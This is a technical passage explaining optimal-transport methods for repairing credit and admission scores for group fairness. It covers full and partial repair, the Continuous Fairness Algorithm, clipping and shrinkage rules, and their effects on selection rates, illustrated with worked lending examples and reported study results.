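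The objection applies to the bank if it has plenty of money and a fixed cutoff of 60. Before the repair, it accepts half of B and nobody in A. With the barycentre it accepts 30% of each, so B applicants with raw scores between 60 and 72 lose their loans even though the bank has enough money to lend to them too. The bank could instead use B's distribution as the target and accept half of each group, or follow Mittelstadt and colleagues and set a minimum acceptance rate for every group. With a minimum of 30%, it would lend to the top 30% of A and leave B at 50%.

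Levelling up has drawbacks too. With B's distribution as the target, the bank would lend to A applicants with raw scores as low as 40. If those scores are accurate, more of these borrowers will default. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) note in *Resource-constrained Fairness* that a default can ruin the customer as well as the lender. The argument for levelling up is much stronger if A's scores are too low because of bias.

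The objection largely disappears when the number of places is fixed. Goethals and colleagues, who include Mittelstadt and Russell, prove that levelling up as far as possible then leads to equality. Suppose the bank can lend to a quarter of its applicants and wants the worst-off group's refusal rate to be as low as possible. It will make every loan it can, since any unused loan could go to the worst-off group. If one group still has a lower refusal rate, moving a loan from it to the other group reduces the worst rate. The worst rate is therefore lowest when the bank lends to a quarter of A and a quarter of B, which is what full repair produces. Leaving some of the money unused to reach equal rates would still count as levelling down.

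The proof assumes that a refusal is always the harm that matters, which is debatable when a loan is likely to end in default. It also concerns only who gets a place. If the bank sets interest rates by the repaired score, repairing scores to the barycentre can still raise rates for B's borrowers without lowering anyone else's. Mittelstadt and colleagues themselves accept some levelling down where a resource is scarce. Their example is US college sport, where men's teams have historically received much more money and most colleges could not afford to fund every team at that level.

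### Ties, small samples and overlapping groups

The formulas use the exact score distributions, but a bank has only a sample of applicants. Chzhen and colleagues turn the formulas into a procedure that needs past applicants' scores and groups but not their repayment records:

1. Split each group's sample into two halves, add a tiny random number to every score, and sort both halves.
2. Find where a new applicant's score falls in the first half of her own group's sample. This gives her rank.
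3. Look up the score at that rank in the second half of every group's sample, and average these scores, weighting each by the group's share of the population.

The random numbers break ties. Suppose a fifth of A, from rank 0.4 to rank 0.6, scored exactly 40. Any fixed map would give all of them the same repaired score, and A's repaired distribution would have a lump that B's lacked. Adding random numbers as small as 0.00001 puts them in an arbitrary order and restores parity, but each person's repaired score then depends on chance. B's scores run from 54 to 66 over those ranks, so the repaired scores run from 47 to 53. Two A applicants with identical raw scores could end up almost 6 points apart.

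The guarantee for full repair is weaker when a group is small. Chzhen and colleagues prove that, whatever the raw scores look like, the largest gap between two groups' repaired cumulative distributions is on average at most 6 / √(N + 1), where N is the size of the smaller group's sample. For N = 100 the bound is about 0.6, which is more than the bank's original gap of 0.5. Guaranteeing an average gap of at most 0.1 takes a sample of about 3,600 people from the smaller group.

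Actual results are usually much better than the guarantee. In 2020 the same researchers tried the repair on five datasets with three kind of model. The largest gap ranged from 0.09 to 0.73 before repair and from 0.01 to 0.12 after it, while the mean squared error rose by 14% to 65%. Some of the repaired gaps look suspiciously small, though. One dataset had only 649 students, with 30% of them in the test set. The repaired gap between male and female students was 0.02 to 0.04, but two random samples the size of those test groups, drawn from the same distribution, would typically differ by about 0.12. The repair may therefore have been fitted to the students it was tested on.

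Software often sorts scores into bins, which creates errors. Zehlike and colleagues used bins one point wide on invented scores for 100,000 people. At θ = 0 the method should change nothing, yet only about three quarters of the top 2,000 stayed there. They warn against using the method to pick the first 10 to 100 people from a ranking. Feldman and colleagues make as many bins as the smallest group has members. If that group has 50 people and another has 5,000, each bin holds 100 people from the larger group, and full repair gives all 100 the same value.

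New applicants' scores may also fall outside the range of the old ones. An A applicant who scores 65 is above every A applicant in the sample, so she gets a rank of 1 and a repaired score of 75, the same as an A applicant who scores 60.

People belong to several groups at once, and a repair for one trait can leave differences between groups defined by another. Suppose half of A are women with scores from 20 to 40 and the other half are men with scores from 40 to 60. After full repair, A has the same score distribution as B, but the women in A have scores from 25 to 50 and the men from 50 to 75. If the bank lends to the top quarter, it lends to half of the men in A and none of the women.

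The obvious solution is to treat each combination of traits as its own group. Feldman and colleagues did this for sex and race in income data on 48,842 people. Repairing the combinations lowered accuracy about as much as the more harmful of the two single-trait repairs, so the two losses did not add together. They suspect the dataset's size helped, since even the smaller combinations had enough people.

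Other datasets have fewer people in some groups. Zehlike and colleagues used records of 21,792 law students, about 0.5% of whom were American Indian. That is around 110 people, or about 55 of each sex if they divide evenly. Dividing groups by other variables leads to the same shortage. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) computes a separate barycentre for each value of a further variable, which requires a score distribution for every group at every value.

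Sometimes the bank has no record of the second trait, so it can't split the groups by that trait. Hu and colleagues warn that the barycentre may then reproduce the hidden differences, because it averages the shapes of the groups' distributions, including any hump produced by a disadvantaged subgroup. This is one of their reasons for choosing the target's shape in advance. A smooth target removes the hump, but rank matching preserves the order within each group, so the subgroup stays at the bottom of its group.

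## Partial repair: one parameter between raw scores and parity

Full repair removes the whole difference between the groups' scores. A bank that thinks bias caused only part of that difference, or that wants to take less away from B's applicants, can repair the scores partially. The Continuous Fairness Algorithm of Zehlike and colleagues does this by moving each score a chosen fraction of the way from its raw value to its fully repaired value.

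### The Continuous Fairness Algorithm

The fraction is the repair strength θ, which runs from 0 to 1. If T_g is the full repair map for group g, the partial repair map is

T_g^θ(x) = (1 − θ) · x + θ · T_g(x)

The bank finds an applicant's within-group rank, looks up the common score at that rank as before, and then mixes that score with the raw one. Full repair multiplies A's scores by 1.25 and B's by 5/6, so partial repair gives

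T_A^θ(x) = (1 + θ/4) · x

T_B^θ(x) = (1 − θ/6) · x

| θ | Range of A | Range of B | A applicant at 60 gets | B applicant at 60 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 60 | 30 to 90 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 21.25 to 63.75 | 28.75 to 86.25 | 63.75 | 57.5 |
| 0.5 | 22.5 to 67.5 | 27.5 to 82.5 | 67.5 | 55 |
| 0.75 | 23.75 to 71.25 | 26.25 to 78.75 | 71.25 | 52.5 |
| 1 | 25 to 75 | 25 to 75 | 75 | 50 |

Members of the same group stay in order at every θ, because the raw score rises with x and T_g never falls, so a mixture of the two never falls. Below θ = 1, the mixture also separates people whom full repair would tie. For example, full repair gives 75 both to an A applicant who scores 60 and to one who scores 65, which is above everyone in the bank's sample. At θ = 0.5, they get 67.5 and 70.

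Between groups, take two applicants with the same raw score s. The part (1 − θ) · s is the same for both and cancels, which leaves

T_A^θ(s) − T_B^θ(s) = θ · (T_A(s) − T_B(s))

The gap between A and B applicants with the same raw score therefore grows in proportion to θ. At a raw score of 60 it is 25θ points, and at 30 it is 12.5θ. No positive θ is small enough to satisfy the Lipschitz condition across groups. Partial repair also shrinks jumps within a group but does not remove them. If full repair pushes two nearly identical A applicants 10 points apart because B has no scores in some range, partial repair pushes them 10θ points apart.

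Fewer applicants overtake someone with a higher raw score as θ falls. Under full repair, an A applicant overtakes every B applicant whose raw score is higher than hers but less than 1.5 times as high. At θ = 0.5 the limit is about 1.23 times, so an A applicant at 50 overtakes B applicants up to 61 instead of up to 75. A random pair with one applicant from each group changes order 13.6% of the time at θ = 0.5 and 31.25% of the time at θ = 1.

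The strength of the repair can also differ between groups. Hacker, Wiedemann and Zehlike (2020), in *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness*, recommend this for people disadvantaged on several grounds at once, whose scores the decision maker may want to move further. They add that the method needs groups of at least several hundred people.

Separate strengths matter for the bank too. Suppose, as before, that bias has pushed A's scores down to four fifths of their proper value and left B's alone. The right correction multiplies A's scores by 1.25 and leaves B's unchanged, which the algorithm does with θ = 1 for A and θ = 0 for B. A single θ cannot do this, because it always lowers B's scores as it raises A's. It can only put the applicants in the right order, which it does at θ = 6/11, about 0.55, where every repaired score is 9% below its proper value. The low scores make no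 difference to a bank with a fixed number of loans, but they matter to a bank that sets interest rates by the score.

Zehlike and colleagues also suggest splitting a disadvantaged group into a high-scoring and a low-scoring part and giving the high scorers a low θ, so that they keep their advantage. This can change the order within the original group. If the bank splits A at 40, fully repairs the lower half and leaves the upper half alone, the best applicant in the lower half goes from 40 to 70 and passes everyone in the upper half.

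### How much disparity a given change removes

Let U be the disparity of the raw scores, defined as the weighted average of the squared Wasserstein distances from the groups' distributions to their barycentre. U also equals the mean squared change that full repair makes, which is 108.3 for the bank.

Consider a person whom full repair would move by m points. Partial repair moves her by θm and leaves her (1 − θ)m points short of the common distribution. That distribution stays where it was, because the weighted average of the groups' scores at each rank does not change. Squaring both distances and averaging over everyone gives

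mean squared change = θ² · U

remaining disparity = (1 − θ)² · U

At θ = 0.5 both are 27.1. The bank has removed three quarters of the disparity for a quarter of what full parity costs.

No other repair offers a better trade-off. Taking square roots turns both quantities back into points. Partial repair moves people by θ√U and leaves the groups (1 − θ)√U from their common distribution, and these distances always add up to √U, or 10.4 points for the bank. If another repair moves people by a points and leaves the groups b points from a common distribution, then moving everyone to the repaired scores and on to that distribution reaches parity in at most a + b points. Any route to parity takes at least √U points, so a + b is at least √U.

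Zehlike and colleagues proved optimality only for θ = 1. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-Off in Regression*, proved it for every strength in between, by a general version of the argument above. They start from the share α of the raw disparity that a decision maker is willing to keep, and look for the scores closest to the raw ones that meet this limit. The answer is partial repair with

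θ = 1 − √α

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* applies the same geometry to causal fairness constraints and again places the partly repaired distribution a fraction 1 − √α of the way to the barycentre.

| Share of disparity kept (α) | θ | Squared change, as a share of full parity's | Average gap between applicants of equal rank | Gap between equal scorers at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
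| 1 | 0 | 0% | 20 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 1.8% | 17.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 8.6% | 14.1 | 7.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 25% | 10 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 47% | 6.3 | 17.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 25 |

Chzhen and Schreuder stress the third row, where halving the disparity adds around 8.5% as much error as full parity does, provided the raw score is the best possible prediction. They conclude that a decision maker can cut disparity by a constant factor without adding much error.

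Much of this apparent advantage comes from measuring in squares. Halving the squared disparity narrows the average gap between applicants of equal rank only from 20 points to 14.1. To halve that gap, the bank needs θ = 0.5, which produces 25% of the squared error at parity. The gap between equal scorers grows in proportion to θ, so it is already 29% of its full size at θ = 0.29. Chzhen and Schreuder extend their result to errors raised to other powers. With plain distances in place of squares, halving the disparity produces half as much error as parity does. How attractive a weak repair looks therefore depends on whether small changes to many people's scores matter as little as squaring implies.

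Many researchers measure disparity by the largest gap between the groups' cumulative distribution functions. Chzhen and Schreuder object that this gap stays the same if every prediction is multiplied by ten, even though the differences between groups grow tenfold. The objection is a good one for salaries but weaker for loans, because a bank that multiplied its scores and its cutoff by ten would accept exactly the same people. The repair that halves the bank's squared disparity narrows the largest gap only from 0.5 to 0.37. Chzhen and Schreuder prove a bound that links the two measures, but for the bank's raw scores it is about 2.6, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1.

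Some developers set a penalty instead of a strength. They minimise the mean squared change plus λ times the remaining disparity. With the two formulas above, this means minimising θ² + λ(1 − θ)², and the minimum lies at

θ = λ / (1 + λ)

A penalty of 1 gives θ = 0.5 and a penalty of 9 gives θ = 0.9. No finite penalty produces full parity.

The formulas also hold when the group weights differ from the groups' shares of the population. Chzhen and Schreuder discuss three choices: weights equal to the shares, weights inversely related to them, and the same weight for every group. Suppose A makes up 10% of applicants. Weights equal to the shares put the common distribution at 29 to 87, close to B's. Equal weights put it at 25 to 75, halfway between the groups, and inverse weights put it at 21 to 63, close to A's. A bank that dislikes pushing a minority towards the majority can therefore use weights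 that differ from the shares, though the repair then no longer minimises the average squared change over all applicants. Such weights also shift the average score, which stays the same at every θ when the weights equal the shares. With equal weights and A at 10%, the average falls from 58 to 58 − 8θ, so an employer who repaired salaries this way would cut the total wage bill.

In practice, the bank has to estimate U from a sample. Chzhen and Schreuder analyze this for a simple model in which the groups' predictions differ only by a constant. A developer who wants to be confident of keeping at most a share α of the disparity must then repair more strongly than 1 − √α. If the estimate of √U is 10 points and the allowance for sampling error is 2, the factor √α shrinks by a fifth, so halving the disparity takes θ = 0.43 instead of 0.29. If the allowance is as large as the estimate, the method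 repairs fully. More data reduces this safety margin, but Chzhen and Schreuder show that any method that reliably meets the limit has a worst-case error of at least (1 − √α)² · U, however large the sample.

### Measuring the harm to individuals

Zehlike and colleagues present θ as a dial between individual and group fairness. For the individual side they use the measure of distorted gaps within groups that full repair minimises, and they call it the *individual fairness error*. In symbols, it is the weighted average over groups g of

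½ · average of ((T_g(x) − T_g(y)) − (x − y))²

where x and y are the raw scores of two members of g. Partial repair changes each of these gaps by θ times as much as full repair does, so the error at strength θ is θ² times the error at full strength.

For the bank, the error is 8.3θ², while the mean squared change is 108.3θ². The error leaves out the 100θ² that comes from moving A up by 10θ points on average and B down by the same amount. But a B applicant would complain that an A applicant with the same score has moved ahead of her, and this shift causes most of that gap.

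In Zehlike and colleagues' college example, A's scores run from 0 to 0.5 and B's from 0.5 to 1, and repair shifts each group by 0.25θ towards the other. No gap within a group changes, so the error is zero at every θ. But the best applicant in A and the worst in B, who started with almost the same score, end up 0.5θ apart. Measured by this error, full parity would sacrifice no individual fairness, so the college would have no reason to choose a smaller θ.

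Zehlike and colleagues know that the repair treats similar people from different groups differently, and they call this the price of group fairness. They compare people only within groups because this conflict makes a comparison across groups impossible to satisfy. That justifies not requiring zero error across groups, but it does not justify leaving the error unmeasured. Hacker and colleagues conflate error within groups with error across groups. They cite the formula above to claim that a high θ raises the individual fairness error because it changes the ranking of people from different groups. But the formula does not include changes in ranking between groups, so the error rises with θ only if the repair also stretches or squeezes the scores within groups.

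We can fix this by applying the same formula to all pairs of applicants, including pairs from different groups. The error is then the variance of the score changes across the whole population. Repair to the barycentre leaves the average score unchanged, so this variance equals the mean squared change, which is 108.3θ² for the bank and 0.0625θ² for the college. The figure still mixes similar and dissimilar pairs, so anyone who cares about equal treatment of equals should also report the gap between applicants with equal raw scores, which for the bank is 25θ at a raw score of 60.

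### Closing the gap unevenly

The Continuous Fairness Algorithm shrinks the gap between the groups by the same proportion at every rank. A bank might prefer to narrow it more at the top, where it makes its lending decisions, or at the bottom. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, derive the best repair for three ways of limiting the gap.

Their derivation starts from a single rank. Suppose the applicants at that rank score a in group A and b in group B, and the repair gives them a′ and b′. With groups of equal size, the squared change splits into two parts:

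½(a′ − a)² + ½(b′ − b)² = (change in their average)² + ¼ · (change in their gap)²

When the groups differ in size, w_A · w_B replaces ¼ and the average is weighted. Any limit on disparity applies only to the gap, so changing the average would alter the scores more without reducing disparity. The best repair therefore keeps the average at every rank and makes the new gaps as close to the old ones as the limit allows. Each applicant then gets the average at her rank, plus or minus her group's part of the new gap.

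The limit itself can take several forms:

- A limit on the average gap leads to *soft-thresholding*. The repair subtracts the same number of points from the gap at every rank, and a gap smaller than that number becomes zero.
- A limit on the root-mean-square gap leads to *shrinkage*, which multiplies every gap by the same factor. This is the Continuous Fairness Algorithm.
- A limit on the largest gap leads to *clipping*. The repair cuts every gap above the limit down to the limit and leaves smaller ones alone.

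In the bank's case, B's score exceeds A's by 10 + 20u at rank u, which is 10 points at the bottom, 30 at the top and 20 on average. The bank could cut the average gap to 10 with any of three methods. Soft-thresholding subtracts 10 from the gap at every rank and leaves 20u. Shrinkage halves every gap and leaves 5 + 10u. Clipping caps the gap at 10, which leaves a gap of 10 at every rank.

| Rule | Remaining gap at rank u | Repaired score in A | Repaired score in B | Largest remaining gap | Mean squared change |
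|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-thresholding | 20u | x + 5 | x − 5 | 20 | 25.0 |
| Shrinkage (θ = 0.5) | 5 + 10u | 1.125x | 0.917x | 15 | 27.1 |
| Clipping | 10 | 1.25x − 5 | 0.833x + 5 | 10 | 33.3 |

All three rules cut the average gap by half, but different people benefit:

| Applicant | Soft-thresholding | Shrinkage | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of A (raw 20) | +5 | +2.5 | 0 |
| Middle of A (raw 40) | +5 | +5 | +5 |
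| Top of A (raw 60) | +5 | +7.5 | +10 |
| Bottom of B (raw 30) | −5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Middle of B (raw 60) | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Top of B (raw 90) | −5 | −7.5 | −10 |

Clipping helps A's best applicants most, so it affects selection most when a bank can lend only to the top of the list. Soft-thresholding helps A's weakest applicants most, though they may still be far below any cutoff. It also treats applicants with equal raw scores most evenly at the top of the range. Two applicants from different groups who both have a raw score of 60 end up 10 points apart under soft-thresholding, compared with 12.5 under shrinkage and 15 under clipping. At a raw score of 30, soft-thresholding leaves the largest gap, 10 points, compared with 6.25 under shrinkage and 2.5 under clipping.

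A bank could choose between the rules by asking what form the bias took. If adversity lowers every score in A by the same number of points, as Binns supposed for the SAT, the same correction for everyone fits best. If bias lowers scores in proportion to their size, the correction should grow with the score, as it does under shrinkage. If the bank suspects that something holds back A's strongest applicants in particular, clipping fits. None of these reasons comes from the mathematics, since soft-thresholding has the smallest squared change in the table only because the bank stated its goal as an average gap, and that rule minimizes squared change under that kind of limit.

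Soft-thresholding can also give exact parity to part of each group and leave the rest unequal. To bring the average gap down to 2.5 points, the bank would subtract 20 points from the gap at every rank. The lower halves of A and B would then have identical scores, but the gap at the top would still be 10 points. Shrinkage would leave a gap of 3.75 points at the top, and clipping would leave 2.5.

All three rules keep each group in order. To see why, compare two ranks and suppose that the raw score rises between them by a in A and by b in B. If b is no larger than a, the gap between the groups does not widen, so A's repaired score rises at least as much as the average of the groups. If b is larger than a, the gap widens by b − a, and the repaired gap widens by no more than that. A's repaired score then rises by at least

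w_A · a + w_B · b − w_B · (b − a) = a

which is never negative. The same reasoning works for B. Wang and colleagues prove that any rule keeps the order if the new gap never falls as the old one grows, never changes by more than the old one does, and is zero whenever the old one is.

A rule without these properties can reverse the order of two applicants in the same group. Suppose the bank closed every gap below 20 points completely and left larger ones alone. An A applicant just below the middle of her group would go from almost 40 to almost 50, and one just above the middle would stay at just over 40.

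With more than two groups, shrinkage and clipping treat the middle group differently. Suppose three equally large groups have members who score 40, 60 and 95 at some rank, and the bank tolerates a gap of 20 points between any two groups. Clipping finds the interval of width 20 that requires the least movement, here 57.5 to 77.5, and moves the outer scores to its ends. This gives 57.5, 60 and 77.5, so the middle group does not move. Shrinkage moves all three scores towards their average of 65 until the largest gap is 20. This gives 55.9, 63.2 and 75.9, which raises the middle group by about 3 points although it was already within 20 points of the lowest group. But when clipping picks a separate interval at each rank, a group's scores can come out in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues then sort them again, and prove that sorting never moves two groups further apart.

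Their method also states its limit in points, while θ and α are relative to the raw disparity. If the raw root-mean-square gap is D points and the limit is ε, shrinkage uses θ = 1 − ε/D, or no repair if D is already below ε. Fixing the limit and fixing θ are therefore equivalent until the scores drift. The bank's D is 20.8, so a limit of 10.4 means θ = 0.5. If the raw gap doubled next year, keeping θ at 0.5 would double the remaining gap, while keeping the limit at 10.4 would raise θ to 0.75.

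In simulations by Wang and colleagues, limiting the gap to half its raw size added about a quarter as much error as exact parity did, as the θ² formula predicts.

### Parity for some people, and repair without group labels

A repair can close some gaps fully instead of narrowing every gap a little. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) compares two penalties for a model that predicts a number for members of two groups. Penalizing the squared Wasserstein distance between the groups' score distributions gives the rule of Chzhen and Schreuder, a compromise in which everyone's score moves. The other penalty is on *total variation*, the share of people whose scores would have to change, by any amount, to make the two distributions identical.

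Total variation leads to an all-or-nothing repair. The method pairs people from the two groups and gives a pair the same score if the resulting loss is smaller than the penalty. Otherwise, both people keep their raw scores. With groups of equal size, the loss is a quarter of the squared gap between the two raw scores, so a penalty of 25 would merge pairs less than 10 points apart. People in pairs with larger gaps would get no repair, although they may have suffered the most from bias. The advantage is that fewer people's scores change. Generali Lince and colleagues describe the choice of penalty as a choice between different ideas of fairness.

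Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, limit the repair differently, by requiring parity only at chosen ranks or cutoffs. They point out that pay-transparency rules often concern medians and quartiles, and that lending audits look at approval rates. Parity at a single cutoff would be enough for a bank that never changed it, but parity could fail if the cutoff moved, as in the earlier example with cutoffs of 50 and 75.

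All of these rules need to know which group a person belongs to when the bank scores her. If the bank does not know, it could guess each applicant's group from her other data and then repair her score as though the guess were right. Generali Lince and colleagues find that this generally fails to produce parity. They derive a repair that uses the strength of the evidence instead. For two groups of equal size, write

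Δ = 4p − 2

where p is the probability, given everything else the bank knows about the applicant, that she belongs to A. Δ is 2 for someone who is certainly in A, −2 for someone who is certainly in B, and 0 for someone about whom the data reveal nothing. People with Δ = 0 keep their raw scores. The method pairs each person with a positive Δ with someone whose Δ is negative and moves the two scores towards each other, each in proportion to the size of that person's Δ. With a penalty of λ on the squared gap, the fraction of the gap that remains is

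1 / (1 + λ(|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|))

With λ = 0.25, if the bank is certain of both people's groups, the repair closes half the gap, which is the same as θ = 0.5. If the bank is only 75% sure of each person's group, their Δ values are 1 and −1, and the repair closes a third of the gap. The same λ can therefore give different people different repair strengths, depending on how sure the bank is of their groups.

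Two applicants with identical data now get identical scores whatever their groups, because the rule does not use group membership directly. But applicants whose data are atypical of their group can now have grounds for complaint. Someone in A whose data resemble those of a typical B applicant has a negative Δ, and where the repair lowers the scores of people with B-like data, it lowers hers too.

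## From repaired scores to decisions: selection rates and measured results

A repaired score matters to most applicants only if it changes whether they get the loan. The bank can lend to a quarter of all applicants, so the repair changes an applicant's outcome only if it moves them into or out of the top quarter.

### The top quarter at each repair strength

At strength θ, the bank ends up lending to A applicants with raw scores above 60 − 10θ and to B applicants with raw scores above 60 + 15θ. These two raw scores become the same repaired score, since

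(1 + θ/4)(60 − 10θ) = (1 − θ/6)(60 + 15θ) = 60 + 5θ − 2.5θ²

and together they let in exactly a quarter of all applicants. A's selection rate is θ/4 and B's is 1/2 − θ/4, which makes the selection-rate ratio

(θ/4) / (1/2 − θ/4) = θ / (2 − θ)

| θ | Raw cutoff in A | Raw cutoff in B | Selection rate in A | Selection rate in B | Ratio | Average raw score of borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
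| 0 | 60 | 60 | 0% | 50% | 0 | 75 |
| 0.25 | 57.5 | 63.75 | 6.25% | 43.75% | 0.14 | 74.6 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 67.5 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 0.33 | 73.4 |
| 0.75 | 52.5 | 71.25 | 18.75% | 31.25% | 0.6 | 71.5 |
| 8/9 | 51.1 | 73.3 | 22.2% | 27.8% | 0.8 | 70.1 |
| 1 | 50 | 75 | 25% | 25% | 1 | 68.8 |

The ratio reaches 0.8 only at θ = 8/9, when just 1.2% of the squared disparity remains. At that point, an A applicant who scored 60 is 22 points ahead of a B applicant with the same score, compared with 25 points at full repair. The weak repair at θ = 0.29, which halves the squared disparity, gives a ratio of 0.17. A bank that judged its repair by the squared disparity could therefore believe it had nearly finished while still lending to B several times as often as to A.

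The last column shows what the bank loses if the raw scores are right. The average raw score of its borrowers is 75 − 6.25θ², so it falls slowly with the first steps away from the raw ranking and faster with later ones. If A's raw scores are too low, the bank's actual loss is smaller than the column shows.

The strength that a given ratio requires also depends on how many loans the bank can make:

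| Share of all applicants who get a loan | Ratio at θ = 0 | Ratio at θ = 0.5 | θ needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

If the bank can fund only a tenth of applicants, it lends to nobody in A until θ passes 0.64. The groups differ most among the highest scores, so the fewer applicants the bank can fund, the more of the gap the repair has to close before it changes who gets a loan. A bank with a fixed cutoff of 60 on the repaired scores would need θ = 0.86, and its total lending would grow from 25% of applicants at θ = 0 to 30% at full repair.

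The three rules that cut the average gap from 20 points to 10 also lead to different decisions:

| Rule | Top 25% of applicants (A / B) | Top 50% (A / B) | Top 75% (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-thresholding | 10% / 40% | 40% / 60% | 70% / 80% |
| Shrinkage (θ = 0.5) | 12.5% / 37.5% | 40% / 60% | 67.5% / 82.5% |
| Clipping | 15% / 35% | 40% / 60% | 65% / 85% |

Clipping does best when the bank lends to a quarter of applicants. If the bank lends to three quarters, the cutoff falls among weaker applicants and the order reverses. Soft-thresholding and shrinkage then pass the 0.8 threshold, while clipping fails with 0.76. The choice makes no difference if the bank lends to half. So a bank that knows roughly how many loans it will make has a practical reason to prefer one rule, in addition to any view about the form of the bias.

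### Parity at one cutoff and at every cutoff

Any cutoff on repaired scores is equivalent to a pair of raw cutoffs, one for each group. Raw cutoffs of 50 for A and 75 for B reach parity without any repair, but only while the bank lends to a quarter of applicants. Repaired scores provide such a pair for every other number of loans. Under full repair, a cutoff of t on the repaired scores means raw cutoffs of 0.8t in A and 1.2t in B, which are 50 and 75 at t = 62.5. If the bank gets more money and lowers t to 50, the raw cutoffs become 40 and 60, and it lends to half of each group.

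Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, start from this problem because the people who deploy a model often change its cutoff later. Their *geometric repair* is the same mixture of raw and fully repaired scores as the Continuous Fairness Algorithm, with λ in place of θ. They measure disparity as the difference between the groups' selection rates, averaged over every possible cutoff. If the bank's scores could run from 0 to 100, this average would be 20 percentage points for the raw scores. It matches the average gap of 20 points between applicants of equal rank, taken as a share of the scale, because both figures measure the area between the two groups' cumulative distribution functions. Partial repair reduces the average to 20(1 − θ) percentage points.

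The difference in selection rates can be large at one cutoff even when the average over cutoffs is small. At θ = 0.5, the highest repaired score is 67.5 in A and 82.5 in B. A bank with a cutoff of 67.5 would lend to 27% of B and to nobody in A, although the average difference in selection rates has fallen to 10 percentage points. In this example, B's top score stays above A's at every θ below 1, so only full repair guarantees a selection-rate ratio of at least 0.8 at every cutoff.

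Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also prove that no other repair removes more of the average difference for the same average movement in scores, measured in points rather than squared points. This holds for two groups of equal size but not in general. If A made up 10% of applicants, full repair would move A's scores by 18 points on average and B's by 2, or 3.6 points per applicant. Moving A onto B's distribution and leaving B alone would reach parity with an average movement of 2 points per applicant.

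They aimed for equal error rates, for which the best strength is usually below 1. They trained models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, searched for the λ that made the average gap smallest, and repeated each experiment ten times. They compared racial groups in one dataset and men and women in the other. In the table, the *true positive rate* is the share of high earners the model correctly identifies. *AUC* is the chance that the model ranks a random high earner above a random lower earner.

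| Records and target | Average gap, before and after | Largest gap at any cutoff, before and after | AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, true positive rate | 0.219, 0.025 | 0.430, 0.068 | 0.834, 0.816 |
| Race, both error rates | 0.142, 0.021 | 0.299, 0.055 | 0.834, 0.816 |
| Sex, true positive rate | 0.065, 0.014 | 0.114, 0.042 | 0.884, 0.882 |
| Sex, both error rates | 0.035, 0.032 | 0.077, 0.079 | 0.884, 0.882 |

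On the race records, the best λ was about 0.73 for the true positive rate and 0.75 for both error rates, and the repair removed most of a large gap with a small loss in ranking quality. On the sex records, the gap in error rates was already small, and the repair left it almost unchanged. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also compared their results with the method of Feldman and colleagues, which repairs the inputs before training. On the sex records, that method reduced the gap in error rates to 0.026, lower than geometric repair did, but its AUC fell to 0.769.

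### Parity only above a cutoff

A bank that will never lend to more than a quarter of its applicants has little reason to equalise the scores of people near the bottom. Charpentier and colleagues warn that full parity can distort scores heavily even when the groups differ only at the top. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, therefore require parity only above a chosen score α. In both of their examples, a hospital that sends high-risk patients to intensive monitoring and a housing office that ranks applicants for subsidised homes, the decision depends on who scores above a line.

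Their basic version also fixes the share p of each group that must score α or less. The best repair then has two parts:

- People with a within-group rank of p or lower keep their raw scores, except that any score above α comes down to α.
- People with a higher rank get the barycentre score at their rank, or a score just above α if the barycentre score is lower than that.

The bank can use p = 0.75 and α = 62.5, the barycentre score at that rank. The repaired scores of the top quarter of each group are then spread evenly from 62.5 to 75, as under full repair. The rest of A keep their raw scores, which go up to 50. In B, applicants with raw scores up to 62.5 keep them, and the 21% of the group with raw scores between 62.5 and 75 all get 62.5. The bank lends to the same people as under full repair, but the mean squared change in scores is 52.8 instead of 108.3.

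But the repair leaves two A applicants with raw scores just below and just above 50 more than 12 points apart, so it breaks the Lipschitz condition even inside A. In simulations, Le Nhat and colleagues found the same pattern of a gap in one group's scores and a cluster in the other's near α. The parity also disappears if the bank's plans change. If it gets enough money to lend to half of its applicants, the cutoff falls among scores that the repair didn't change, and the bank lends to 30% of A and 70% of B, as it would without the repair.

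In a second version, the decision maker sets only α, and the method picks the p that changes scores least. This can reduce lending. With α = 62.5, that p is about 0.86, so only 14% of each group scores above the line, compared with 46% of B and none of A before the repair. The mean squared change falls only from 52.8 to 48.0, while the bank refuses many B applicants whom it could afford to accept. Le Nhat and colleagues caution that a badly chosen α or p can produce unintended allocations, and a bank with a fixed cutoff would do better to set p itself.

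For real data they used 22,342 law students, 1,994 US communities and 20,640 California districts, with the districts grouped into north and south. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 56% of the records, fitted the repair on 24% and tested it on the remaining 20%, repeating this 20 times. The repair achieved parity above α on all three datasets. As α rose, the prediction error fell towards that of the unrepaired model and the disparity over the whole range grew. They also prove that the expected gap above α shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's sample size, however poor the underlying model is. This guarantee covers only parity, not the accuracy of the scores.

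### Tests of the Continuous Fairness Algorithm

Zehlike and colleagues tested their algorithm on synthetic and real scores. They measured how much of the original ranking it preserved and how far down the list one had to go before a disadvantaged group was fairly represented.

For the first question, Zehlike and colleagues used *normalised discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG), a measure from research on search engines. It adds up the raw scores of the people at the top of the repaired list, with less weight for lower positions, and divides by the same sum for the raw list. A value of 1 means the repaired ranking is as good as the raw one. They treated the raw ranking as perfect so that the loss would look as large as possible.

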